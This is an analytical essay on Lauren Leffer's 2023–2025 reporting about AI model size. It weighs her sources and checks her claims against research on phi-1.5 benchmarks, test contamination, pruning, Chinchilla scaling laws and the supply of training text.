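# Lauren Leffer's reporting on AI model size and the case for smaller models

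## Leffer's articles on model size and the people they quote

Lauren Leffer is a science journalist who has written since 2023 about the growth of AI language models, its drawbacks, and whether smaller models could do some of the work. Before journalism she was a research entomologist, a park naturalist and a curriculum developer, according to her Science News biography. She has reported breaking news for the technology site Gizmodo, according to her Inverse biography. She also held a technology reporting fellowship at Scientific American, where she later became a contributing writer.

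Leffer covers the subject most fully in *When It Comes to AI Models, Bigger Isn’t Always Better*, published in Scientific American in November 2023. She grants that the largest models are the most capable but argues that smaller ones could ease several problems that size has caused.

### The terms behind the argument

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It computes these probabilities by multiplying and adding long lists of numbers. Its parameters are the numbers in the model that stay the same whatever the user types. The straight-line formula y = ax + b has two parameters, a and b. Microsoft's Phi-1.5, Leffer's main example, has 1.3 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion. People in the field now tend to call a language model small if it has up to roughly ten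 billion parameters, though this cutoff is a convention and has changed over time.

Leffer defines parameters as "the weights and variables that determine how an AI responds to an input", which is close enough. She also describes bigger models as containing more "information and code", but "code" is misleading. The program that runs a model of this kind is short and hardly changes as the file of parameters grows.

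Training sets those numbers. Developers start from random values, feed the model text, measure how badly it predicts each next word, and adjust every parameter slightly to improve the prediction. They repeat this over an enormous amount of text, called the training data. Afterwards the parameters stay fixed unless the developers fine-tune the model by training it further on narrower material, such as user feedback.

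Inference means using a trained model to answer a request. A plain network of this type uses every parameter to produce each word or word piece, with roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter. Phi-1.5 therefore needs about 2.6 billion operations per word or word piece, and GPT-3 about 350 billion. This is the basic reason larger models cost more to run and use more electricity long after training ends. Developers compare models by giving them the same set of test questions, called a benchmark.

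### The argument of November 2023

Leffer wrote that Microsoft had announced phi-2, the successor to phi-1.5, "last week", and that an energy analysis in the journal *Joule* had appeared "last month". Microsoft Research's *Phi-2* shows that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced the model at the company's Ignite conference, which VentureBeat (2023) placed one week after OpenAI's developer day of November 6. The *Joule* analysis came out in October. These dates put the article in the week of November 20. Bushwick (2023), an associate technology editor at the magazine, presented it as "this week's featured story" in a newsletter of the same title on Tuesday, November 21, so it appeared no later than that day, and the only plausible earlier date is Monday the 20th.

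Leffer opens with the case for size and makes it in her own voice. The models behind ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard had well over 100 billion parameters, she writes, and "bigger AI tends to be more capable AI". Her evidence is that chatbots had begun to pass university exams and entrance tests for medical schools. Then comes the price: large models are unwieldy and energy-hungry, and hard to build and run. (OpenAI had published no parameter count for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so when Leffer puts phi-1.5 at about a hundredth the size of GPT-3.5, the ratio is an estimate, presumably carried over from GPT-3.)

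Leffer presents phi-1.5 as evidence that there is an alternative to large models. A team at Microsoft described it in a technical report that September. Like GPT-3.5, it is a transformer, a network design that relates the words of a text to one another. In its developers' tests, it performed about as well as models five to ten times larger. Leffer writes that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard were still more capable. Ronen Eldan, a principal researcher at Microsoft and co-author of the report, told her that setting phi-1.5 against GPT-4 was "like comparing a middle school student and an undergraduate student".

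The middle of the article covers the possible advantages of smaller models, starting with energy use. Leffer cites an estimate of ChatGPT's daily electricity use from Sajjad Moazeni, a computer engineer at the University of Washington, and Matthew Stewart, a computer engineer at Harvard, says that smaller models need far less power. Eva Portelance, who researches computational and cognitive linguistics at the Mila-Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, argues that only a handful of companies can afford to build and modify the largest models, and that thinking small "can in some sense democratize AI".

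Stewart also argues for running language models on everyday devices. He works on edge computing, which runs software on local machines instead of in distant data centers, and he has built machine-learning sensor systems small enough to fit on a single drone. A language model on a watch or a refrigerator could answer its owner without sending raw data over the network, so he counts privacy among the main benefits. Such a model could also have fewer abilities, since a refrigerator's chatbot would not need to write code. Leffer mentions past analyses in which researchers cut large models by as much as 60 percent "without sacrificing performance in all areas", though this wording does not specify how many areas did suffer. Stewart expects small, specialized models to be the next major trend among companies that want to make money from AI.

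Leffer then turns from users to researchers. Brenden Lake, a computational cognitive scientist at New York University, told her that nobody can work out what each parameter of a very large model does. He would "rather try to understand a million parameters than a billion parameters". Lake and Portelance both want models that help explain how people learn, and people learn from very little data. A model trained on a vast range of text is hard to compare with a person, because the breadth of its training data can hide what it fails to understand. Lake adds that developers get diminishing returns from training large models on big datasets: good data become harder to find, energy costs mount, and performance improves more slowly. Leffer ends by quoting Sébastien Bubeck, another of phi-1.5's developers at Microsoft, who describes his aim as "finding the minimal ingredients for the sparks of intelligence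 to emerge".

Most of this amounts to the claim that a small model is enough for many purposes, which even someone who expects great things from much larger models can accept. Lake's point about diminishing returns is bolder because it bears on whether building larger models is worth the money at all. Leffer gives it one short paragraph near the end, and little else in the article supports reading her title as a forecast about the industry.

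The word "small" also covers quite different things. Microsoft trained phi-1.5 as a small model from the start, whereas the 60 percent figure comes from large models that researchers cut down afterwards. Stewart's drone systems are sensors and don't process language. Good results with one are therefore weak evidence about another. Taken literally, Lake's preference for a million parameters over a billion even counts against phi-1.5. Leffer also tends to discuss smaller models and smaller datasets together, although a developer can shrink either without the other.

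### The balance of sources

Leffer cites Moazeni only for a number. The other five experts all have a professional interest in small models. Eldan and Bubeck helped to build phi-1.5, and Microsoft Research names both among the contributors to phi-2. Stewart's field is computing on tiny devices, and Lake and Portelance study human learning, for which compact models are better research tools. This doesn't discredit them, since the people who work on small models know the most about them. But Leffer quotes nobody who argues for further scaling of parameters, training data and computing power.

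The case for large models therefore rests on Leffer's own sentences and on Eldan's comparison. His remark is somewhat credible because he ranks his own model well below OpenAI's GPT-4. But the comparison hurt his employer, Microsoft, less than it might seem, because Microsoft was also a major investor in OpenAI.

Ananthaswamy (2023) had already asked much the same question in *In AI, Is Bigger Better?*, a *Nature* feature published that March, and reported the case for larger models. Some researchers hoped that larger LLMs, trained on more data, might learn through pattern recognition alone to solve problems that seem to require reasoning. The feature treated results from Minerva, Google's mathematics model, as a hint that they were right, and also discussed the expense and energy use. Leffer had heard a similar point in October, when Alex de Vries, who wrote the *Joule* analysis, told her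 in an interview for Scientific American's *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity* that enlarging models raises their power demand but is also how companies make them more robust.

In Leffer's defense, OpenAI, the best-known builder of giant models, was not promoting them strongly that year. In April, Meyer (2023) reported its chief executive's view in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*.

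The gap probably matters little for the sufficiency claim, since a believer in scaling would have no reason to dispute that a refrigerator can manage with a modest chatbot. It matters more for diminishing returns, where Lake is the only source and an opponent could have replied that slower gains may still be worth paying for. Two other omissions seem to deserve as much attention. No outside researcher assesses phi-1.5, so the only assessments of its quality come from its developers. And in the October interview, de Vries had warned that greater efficiency tends to raise demand until the saving disappears. Leffer leaves this objection out in November, though it bears directly on the energy argument.

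Leffer quotes a wider range of people in some other articles. A few weeks earlier, for Scientific American's *New Training Method Helps AI Generalize like People Do*, she asked three outside scientists about one of Lake's studies, and one of them, Ruslan Salakhutdinov of Carnegie Mellon University, described what the method could not do. In her later energy article, Science News' *Generative AI is an energy hog*, de Vries says that "bigger is better works for generative AI", but not for the environment. Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory describes gains in productivity, and David Patterson, an engineer at Google, disputes the energy estimates and argues that stopping now would hold back a young technology.

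### Related articles, August 2023 to January 2025

Leffer's other pieces on the subject, all but one of them for Scientific American, fall on both sides of the November article.

- August 2023: In *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, she explained why further training can damage a model's behavior, starting from a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent in a few months.
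- October 2023: Her interview with de Vries dealt with the electricity that AI servers might use by 2027, and produced the comparison between Google and Ireland that she repeated in November.
- October 2023: *Your Personal Information Is Probably Being Used to Train Generative AI Models*, which stands next to the interview on her Scientific American author page, took up the other half of scaling, the companies' appetite for data.
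- Late October 2023: The article on Lake's study described a small transformer that learned to recombine invented words after practice on specially designed tasks.
- February 2024: In *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*, she reported on a model that picked up word meanings from footage recorded by one child's head-mounted camera.
- Late 2024: The Science News article weighed the electricity and water that generative AI consumes against its possible benefits.
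- January 2025: *Do Chatbots Just Need More Time to ‘Think’?* covered test-time compute, the practice of spending extra computation while a model answers instead of enlarging the model.

In November 2023, Leffer attributed the claim about diminishing returns to Lake. By January 2025, she was writing without attribution that the "brute-force approach" of ever larger models and datasets "is now offering diminishing returns".

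### Use of her reporting by others

The few documented uses of Leffer's work concern her other articles, not the one on model size. The clearest credit is in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*, which names her as the interviewer for a quotation from Lake and also draws on her interviews with Portelance and the psychologist Jess Sullivan. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 article of hers, presumably the one on personal information, as one of three references for the concern that developers scrape vast amounts of data from the internet. It cites the article only to show that people have raised this concern, not for any finding.

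Most other references to Leffer's articles are reposts and listings, some by institutions whose people she had quoted. Lake's laboratory lists two of her articles in its *Press Highlights*. A University of Chicago climate site reposted her Science News article, in which two of the university's computer scientists appear, and the Genetic Literacy Project reprinted part of the August 2023 piece.

The analyst firm Bloor Research relied more on that August piece, treating GPT-4's sharp drop in accuracy at identifying prime numbers as an early sign of deteriorating performance. Leffer had reported the same figures but warned against that reading, writing that the model's real ability to identify primes probably never changed. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, suggested to her that GPT-4 had merely switched its default answer from "yes" to "no", and may not have been testing for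 primes in either month.

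## How capable small models are

Phi-1.5, Leffer's main example of a small model that performs about as well as larger ones, is strongest on questions that need common sense or a few steps of reasoning, and weaker on those that depend on memorized facts.

### Phi-1.5 and its scores

In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) studied how small a language model can be and still show common sense. They reused the network design of phi-1, an earlier Microsoft model for writing Python code, and focused on the training text. They had language models write about 20 billion tokens (words or word pieces) of textbook-style text on subjects such as science, daily activities and how people think. They started from 20,000 selected topics and put samples of web text into the prompts to keep the output varied. They then added phi-1's 7 billion tokens of training data, including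 6 billion tokens of code from the web, the only part of the mix that no language model had written.

The model was trained on 150 billion tokens, or about five passes through its 30-billion-token dataset. Training took 1,500 GPU hours, compared with more than 80,000 for Llama-7B, a Meta model with about five times as many parameters.

The scores below, in percent, come from Li and colleagues. WinoGrande tests common sense with two-choice questions, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems, and HumanEval is a set of short Python programming problems. Vicuna-13B is a chatbot that other researchers built from one of Meta's Llama models. The "web-only" model is a version of phi-1.5 that the team trained on filtered web text and code, with no synthetic text.

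| Model | Parameters (billions) | WinoGrande | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 1.3 | 73.4 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.1 |
| phi-1.5-web-only | 1.3 | 60.4 | 30.9 | under 3 | 17.2 |
| Llama2-7B | 7 | 69.1 | 45.3 | 14.6 | 12.8 |
| Vicuna-13B | 13 | 70.8 | – | – | 13.4 |
| Llama-65B | 65 | – | – | 50.9 | 23.7 |

Phi-1.5 beats Llama2-7B on three of these four tests but clearly loses on MMLU, which tests knowledge. It also scores higher on SQuAD, 72 percent to 67, where the answer is in a passage supplied with the question. These results suggest that Phi-1.5 reads and reasons fairly well but can store fewer facts than Llama2-7B.

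The math scores are not quite comparable. Li and colleagues mark phi-1.5's 40.2 as "via coding", presumably because the model wrote a program to work out each answer, but they don't mark the Llama scores this way. When Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) gave every model the same format in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, phi-1.5 kept most of its lead, scoring 32.4 percent to Llama2-7B's 14.1 percent.

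Leffer's estimate that phi-1.5 is a hundredth the size of GPT-3.5 could be far from correct. Phi-1.5 is about 1/135 the size of GPT-3, but OpenAI may have run its free chatbot on a model smaller than GPT-3 to save money. Whatever the ratio, phi-1.5 did much worse on newly written school math problems, where Zhang and colleagues measured 27.4 percent for phi-1.5 and 75.0 percent for GPT-3.5.

### Contamination

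A model can do well on a public benchmark because its training data contained the questions or close copies of them. To measure how much this contamination had inflated scores on GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, created GSM1k. They paid people to write its 1,205 new problems in the same style and barred them from using language models. The two sets seem well matched. People asked to pick the new problem out of a group of five were right 21.8 percent of the time, barely better than chance, and people given 15 minutes solved slightly more of the new problems than the old. A model that does clearly worse on GSM1k has therefore probably been fitted too closely to GSM8K.

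| Model | Parameters (billions) | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 1.3 | 32.4 | 27.4 |
| phi-2 | 2.7 | 56.6 | 50.4 |
| Phi-3-mini (4k version) | 3.8 | 78.8 | 74.8 |
| Llama2-70B | 70 | 55.2 | 54.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | unpublished | 76.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4 | unpublished | 91.1 | 92.3 |

The phi models lose four to six points each, while the scores of Llama2-70B and OpenAI's models hardly change. Phi-1.5 loses about a sixth of its score and Phi-3-mini about a twentieth. The gap also depends on the prompt. With worked examples from outside GSM8K, Phi-3-mini loses less than a point, but phi-1.5 still loses five.

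AI Business' *Microsoft Launches Phi-2* reported that phi-2 outperforms models up to 25 times its size. Phi-2 scores slightly higher than Llama2-70B, which is about 26 times its size, on the old questions, but four points lower on the new ones.

Still, four points behind a model of that size is impressive, and Zhang and colleagues likewise defend phi-2 by noting that it solved over half of a set of problems it could not have seen. They also doubt that leaked questions fully explain the score gaps. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K questions, a sign of having seen them, did tend to show larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36. Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark indirectly, by collecting training material that resembles it or by keeping whichever version of the model scores best. Indirect fitting seems a real possibility for phi, since its synthetic textbooks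 included exercises with answers. GSM1k can't show how far such practice carries over to other kinds of problem, because its questions are the same kind as GSM8K's.

The Phi series did better in a later test. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports how models performed when researchers changed the numbers in GSM8K questions. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, made logical errors on 6 percent more of the altered questions than of the originals, while Phi-3 Mini made them on 2 percent fewer. This is evidence against the idea that Phi-3 Mini had memorized answers, but weaker evidence against memorized methods, which would still work with new numbers.

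### The prime-number test

A test score can mislead even when no questions have leaked into the training data. In a test that Leffer covered for Scientific American, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6 percent in March 2023 to 2.4 percent in June. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a program could have scored 100 percent by always answering "yes", or zero by always answering "no", without doing any arithmetic.

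Kapoor suggested to Leffer that only the default answer had changed, which is easy to check by also testing numbers that are not prime. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study, describes a trial with 500 such composite numbers, none with a factor below 30. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither could tell the two apart.

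Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) then added 500 composites of their own to the test. The revised version of their paper, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, reports that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June, when it called 99.7 percent of all the numbers composite. The March score is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because Chen and colleagues drew the composites at random, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5, so the last digit alone shows that they are not prime. If the March version still recognized nearly all the primes, it must have got about 70 percent of the composites right, not much more than a last-digit check would. The researchers found the reasoning mostly sound in eight March answers that they read closely, but in one answer the model stated that 4323 is not divisible by 3, though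 3 × 1441 = 4323.

On the same mixed test in June, GPT-3.5 scored 76.2 percent, far above GPT-4. This probably doesn't show that GPT-3.5 was better at math, because GPT-4 had stopped writing out its steps and its answers averaged about four characters. Comparisons between small and large models can mislead in the same way, especially when they use only one benchmark and one style of prompt.

### Dependence on larger models

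Phi-1.5 also relied heavily on the big models that Leffer presents it as an alternative to. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Textbooks Are All You Need* that GPT-3.5 wrote the textbooks and exercises for phi-1, about a billion tokens. Li and colleagues used the same method to produce 20 billion tokens for phi-1.5, though they don't name the model that wrote them. The synthetic text made a large difference. The web-only version in the first table, with the same number of parameters, scored at the level of random guessing on GSM8K and half as well as phi-1.5 on HumanEval.

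The 1,500 hours of training also exclude the computing used to write the textbooks and to train the model that wrote them. So phi-1.5 is poor evidence that the field didn't need very large models.

Phi-1.5's results suggest that most users could do without running a large model. A developer pays for the training text once but saves money on every request a small model handles. Li and colleagues add that creating such a dataset takes not only computing power but also repeated attempts, careful choice of topics and a sense of the gaps in the model's knowledge. Filtering web text also helped, even without synthetic text. The web-only version scored 32.9 percent on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. Falcon-rw-1.3B, a model of the same size trained on the full web collection from which Microsoft took a small part, scored 28.2 percent.

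Leffer had recommended "smaller models and datasets," but Microsoft soon began training its small phi models on much more data. It trained phi-3-mini on 3.3 trillion tokens, 22 times as many as phi-1.5 processed, though phi-3-mini has about three times as many parameters.

### Paring down large models

The 60 percent figure in Leffer's article concerns pruning, in which researchers take a finished network and set many of its parameters to zero. The best-known candidate for her source is the method of Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*. They treat the network one layer at a time. If W is the layer's table of parameters and X the inputs that reach it from some sample text, they look for a mask M of zeros and ones, and adjusted parameters Ŵ, that make this quantity as small as possible:

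‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so M determines which parameters are kept. The pruned layer should produce nearly the same output as the original. Finding an exact solution is impractical for large networks, so SparseGPT works through the table in blocks, removes the parameters that affect the output least, and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. Pruning a model with 175 billion parameters this way takes about four hours on a single graphics processor and requires no retraining.

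Frantar and Alistarh removed half the parameters of OPT-175B, Meta's open model of GPT-3's size, and its average score on five tests went from 70.3 to 70.5 percent. Simply deleting the smallest parameters instead lowered the average to 31.1 percent. Their method could remove 60 percent of the parameters with very little increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Smaller models lost more from pruning. Removing half of OPT-1.3B's parameters raised its perplexity from 14.6 to 17.5.

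But Leffer wrote that researchers had pared models down "without sacrificing performance in all areas", which fits another paper better. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) used SparseGPT to prune models of up to 33 billion parameters and examined which abilities declined first. Their paper came out in October, the month before Leffer's article. She mentions "past analyses", so she may have had both papers in mind.

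In tests by Jin and colleagues, pruning a model, or removing some of its parameters, mainly reduced its knowledge of facts. They counted a loss of up to 5 percent of the original accuracy as acceptable. Within that limit, they could remove only 30 percent of the parameters when the models had to answer trivia questions from memory, but 50 to 60 percent when they supplied a text containing the answer. They could remove 70 percent when the text contradicted what the model had learned in training and the task was to follow the text.

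*Compressing LLMs* (2023) also reports that removing only 25 to 30 percent of a model's weights sometimes caused serious losses on its benchmark, while perplexity barely changed. According to *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), models pruned in regular patterns that suit the hardware lost over 97 percent of their accuracy on one set of factual questions. SparseGPT's good perplexity figures are therefore weaker evidence that its pruned models keep their abilities.

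The 60 percent ceiling has since risen. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes earlier work in which performance fell sharply when cuts exceeded 50 to 70 percent, and newer work that keeps models functional after 90 percent cuts by training them further, though they may still perform worse than the uncut models.

A 175-billion-parameter model pruned by 60 percent still has 70 billion parameters, more than fifty times as many as phi-1.5. *Compressing LLMs* also found that a pruned large model does worse than an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, which favors training a small one from the start. But training a smaller model weakens factual recall first, just as pruning does. Jin and colleagues found this by comparing separately trained models of different sizes, and phi-1.5's scores on MMLU and SQuAD suggest the same.

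### Models for one job

Stewart's argument avoids most of these difficulties, because a specialized model only has to do its own job, not match a large model in general. Phi-1, for example, has the same design and size as phi-1.5, but Gunasekar and colleagues trained it only for Python and finished with a round of coding exercises. It scored 50.6 percent on HumanEval, against 34.1 for phi-1.5 and 23.7 for Llama-65B. A version with 350 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Llama-65B, still scored 45 percent.

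HumanEval consists of short, self-contained functions, and coding exercises are close to ideal preparation for it, so these scores are weak evidence of how well a model can maintain a large program. That may not matter much for a narrow product. A company that wants a chatbot for a refrigerator can test it on the requests refrigerator owners make and ignore its MMLU score.

The pruning results also suggest how to build such a product. If small models are poor at remembering facts but good at using text they are given, the developer can supply the recipes or the manual with each question. Jin and colleagues propose this, and also suggest sending requests to a smaller model when they depend mainly on supplied information. The harder part is probably predicting which requests will come. A general model may handle an unexpected question passably, while a specialized one may give a fluent wrong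 answer that someone has to catch.

### Small models since 2023

The gap between phi-1.5 and GPT-3.5 did not last. In April 2024 Microsoft released phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, and wrote that it rivaled GPT-3.5. Zhang and colleagues tested both models on GSM1k, a set of new questions that the developers could not have prepared for, and phi-3-mini scored 74.8 percent to GPT-3.5's 75.0, though the test covers only school arithmetic. Microsoft was still extending the series a year later, when it published the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025).

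Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in its *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that the best open models that could run on one consumer graphics card trailed the most capable models of any kind by a year or less. Open models are those whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI used several measures, including MMLU, the science test GPQA and LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. Some of these open models exceed the ten-billion-parameter convention for "small" but still fit on one card because developers can store each parameter less precisely to save memory. The small models also remain behind, because the largest models keep improving while they catch up.

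Prices have fallen even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents a question to score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, which Tabarrok (2026) calculates as a roughly 725-fold fall in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. This fall is unusually steep, since the average rate would give about a 47-fold fall over 18 months. The average comes from five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill, which Roodman (2026) followed from 2023 in *The plunging price of thought*. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower rate of 5 to 10 times a year.

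These numbers are costs per task, which depend on the hardware, the seller's margin, the efficiency of the software and the length of the answer as well as on parameter count. Some networks also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A 4-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning is more expensive to run than a 70-billion-parameter model that answers in 200 tokens, because at two operations per parameter per token the smaller model does about 80 trillion operations and the larger one does 28 trillion. *The Price of Progress* attributes the fall in cost to economic forces and better hardware as well as to better algorithms, so smaller models can explain at most part of it.

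Tabarrok concludes that cheap open models threaten the companies with the most capable models less than one might think, if those companies also keep cutting the price of any given level of performance. This complicates Stewart's forecast. A business that wants a modest chatbot can rent one from the same company that sells the best model, without knowing how many parameters it has.

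## Whether more parameters and data keep improving a model

In Leffer's 2023 article, Lake claimed that scaling brings diminishing returns. Leffer repeated the claim in her own voice for Scientific American in January 2025, but added the word "now". Returns on scaling have always diminished, at a rate researchers could roughly predict, so the "now" is the part that needs checking.

### The scaling formula

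Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E, estimated at 1.69, is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. A (406.4) and B (410.7) are constants from the fit. A/N^0.34 is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^0.28 is the extra loss from limited training.

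A hundredfold rise in parameters divides the parameter term of the loss by 100^0.34, or about 4.8. Going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters therefore lowers that term by 0.28, from 0.354 to 0.074, while going from 100 billion to 10 trillion lowers it by only 0.06, to about 0.015. With 1.4 trillion training tokens in each case, the total loss falls from 2.21 to 1.93 to 1.87. Adding data also has diminishing returns, since a hundredfold rise in tokens divides the data term by about 3.6.

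Lake was right, but the same was true of much smaller models. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the pattern as a power law, which looks like a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A company that can keep multiplying its budget by ten will see steady progress, but each step costs ten times as much as the last.

Hoffmann and colleagues' results also support Leffer's title better than phi-1.5 does, though her article doesn't mention them. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more parameters and more tokens. DeepMind had trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team used about the same computation to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent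 on MMLU, over seven points more than Gopher. This supports training smaller models on larger datasets, whereas Leffer recommended shrinking both.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected the fit. It recovered 240 of the results from the colors of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again, finding exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37 and a floor, E, of 1.82. Hoffmann's team had rounded the data exponent too coarsely, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The original fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected one implies about 20, the ratio the team used for Chinchilla. In the hundredfold example, the divisor barely changes, from 4.8 to 5.0. The higher floor matters more, since a model with 100 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens now has only about 0.15 of loss left to remove, down from 0.24.

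Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the 20-to-1 ratio holds even though the published parameter counts may be off by up to 15 percent. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows, however, that the formula predicts the loss of much larger training runs poorly. Because its predictions get worse as the gap in computation grows, the figure for 10 trillion parameters is an illustration rather than a forecast.

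The ratio also accounts only for the cost of training. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers train small models on far more data per parameter than this because small models are cheaper to run. Microsoft trained phi-3-mini on nearly 870 tokens per parameter.

### What a small fall in loss can buy

A hundredfold increase that lowers loss by only 0.06 can still make a model much better at some tasks, because loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation, and a larger model raises the probability of the right result from 10 to 90 percent. The average loss falls by only about 0.002, yet the model has gone from useless to fairly reliable at that kind of calculation.

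Long tasks magnify small gains in accuracy too. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time has about an 8 percent chance of finishing a 50-step task without a mistake. At 99 percent per step, the chance is about 61 percent. Lake's claim is true of loss but may not hold for the tasks people care about. The formula doesn't predict which abilities a lower loss will bring, so it can't be used to decide whether the next increase is worth its price.

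### The supply of text

Developers may run short of text before extra parameters stop helping. Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Leffer for Scientific American in October 2023 that once a model has been trained on the whole internet, "there's no second Internet to feed it".

By then, companies had taken much of the data that was easy to reach, as Leffer described in Scientific American's *Your Personal Information Is Probably Being Used to Train Generative AI Models*. Programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and index what they find, and scrapers download it. Google's parent company can use the crawlers it built for its search engine, while OpenAI trained GPT-3 partly on Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Almost anything visible without a login can end up in a training set, including blogs, Reddit threads and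 voter-registration databases. Some crawlers also get past paywalls. Meta trained a model partly on Books3, a collection of more than 170,000 pirated and copyrighted books. Companies also use material from their own users, such as public Facebook posts and some conversations with Amazon's Alexa.

AI companies have become more secretive about their training data. Meta published a general breakdown of the data for its first LLaMA model but far less for Llama 2, and OpenAI disclosed nothing about GPT-4's training data, citing competition. Outsiders therefore have to estimate how much unused text remains.

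In Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for text quality and repeated training on the same text. They expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a much lower figure, about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text, with current training sets already approaching that limit.

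The thirtyfold gap is probably mostly due to different definitions of good text. Raw text is still plentiful. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts typical training sets at 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens and Common Crawl at probably more than 100 trillion, with billions of pages added every month. Under the corrected formula, increasing the training data from 20 trillion tokens to 300 trillion would lower the loss by only about 0.02. This extrapolates far beyond the experiments behind the formula, but it suggests that a shortage of new text might hurt less than Solar-Lezama's remark implies.

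The quality of training text seems to matter more than the quantity. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public datasets from 2019 to 2025 with training recipes published in the same years. Better data cut the computation needed for a given test score 12-fold, while better models and training methods cut it 3.7-fold. However, their largest runs used less than one fifty-thousandth of Chinchilla's computation, and their tests were fairly easy. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements in method help little in small runs and much more in large ones, so Patel and Han may have understated the contribution of methods.

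Models can also write training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this works in mathematics, programming and formal reasoning, where a model can propose solutions and check which are correct. Researchers are still exploring whether separately trained verifier models could extend the approach to subjects where answers are harder to check. Phi-1.5's synthetic textbooks suggest that unverified prose can help too, at least when a more capable model writes it for a smaller one.

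### Learning from less data

Leffer covered two of Lake's experiments as possible alternatives to adding ever more data. The earlier one, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023), used an invented language in which "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so that "dax fep" meant three red circles. Lake and Baroni trained a transformer with about 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 small puzzles, each with its own randomly generated rules. Then they gave it 14 worked examples from a language not used in training and 10 new instructions to translate. The model from the best training run got every answer right, while 25 people averaged 80.7 percent. Leffer reported that GPT-4 scored 58 percent.

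GPT-4 had only the examples to work from, whereas the small network had trained on this exact kind of puzzle 100,000 times. The network's ability to generalize was also limited. On two standard benchmarks, versions of it got every item wrong when the answer had to be longer than those in training or the sentence had an unfamiliar structure.

Leffer also wrote that the model couldn't grasp words it had not been introduced to, which needs qualifying. One version had an error rate of 0.22 percent with a verb it had seen in only one example, but the network had no way to produce output symbols that were new to it. Lake and Baroni suggest giving large language models this kind of practice alongside their ordinary training, which would make it more an addition to scale than a replacement for it.

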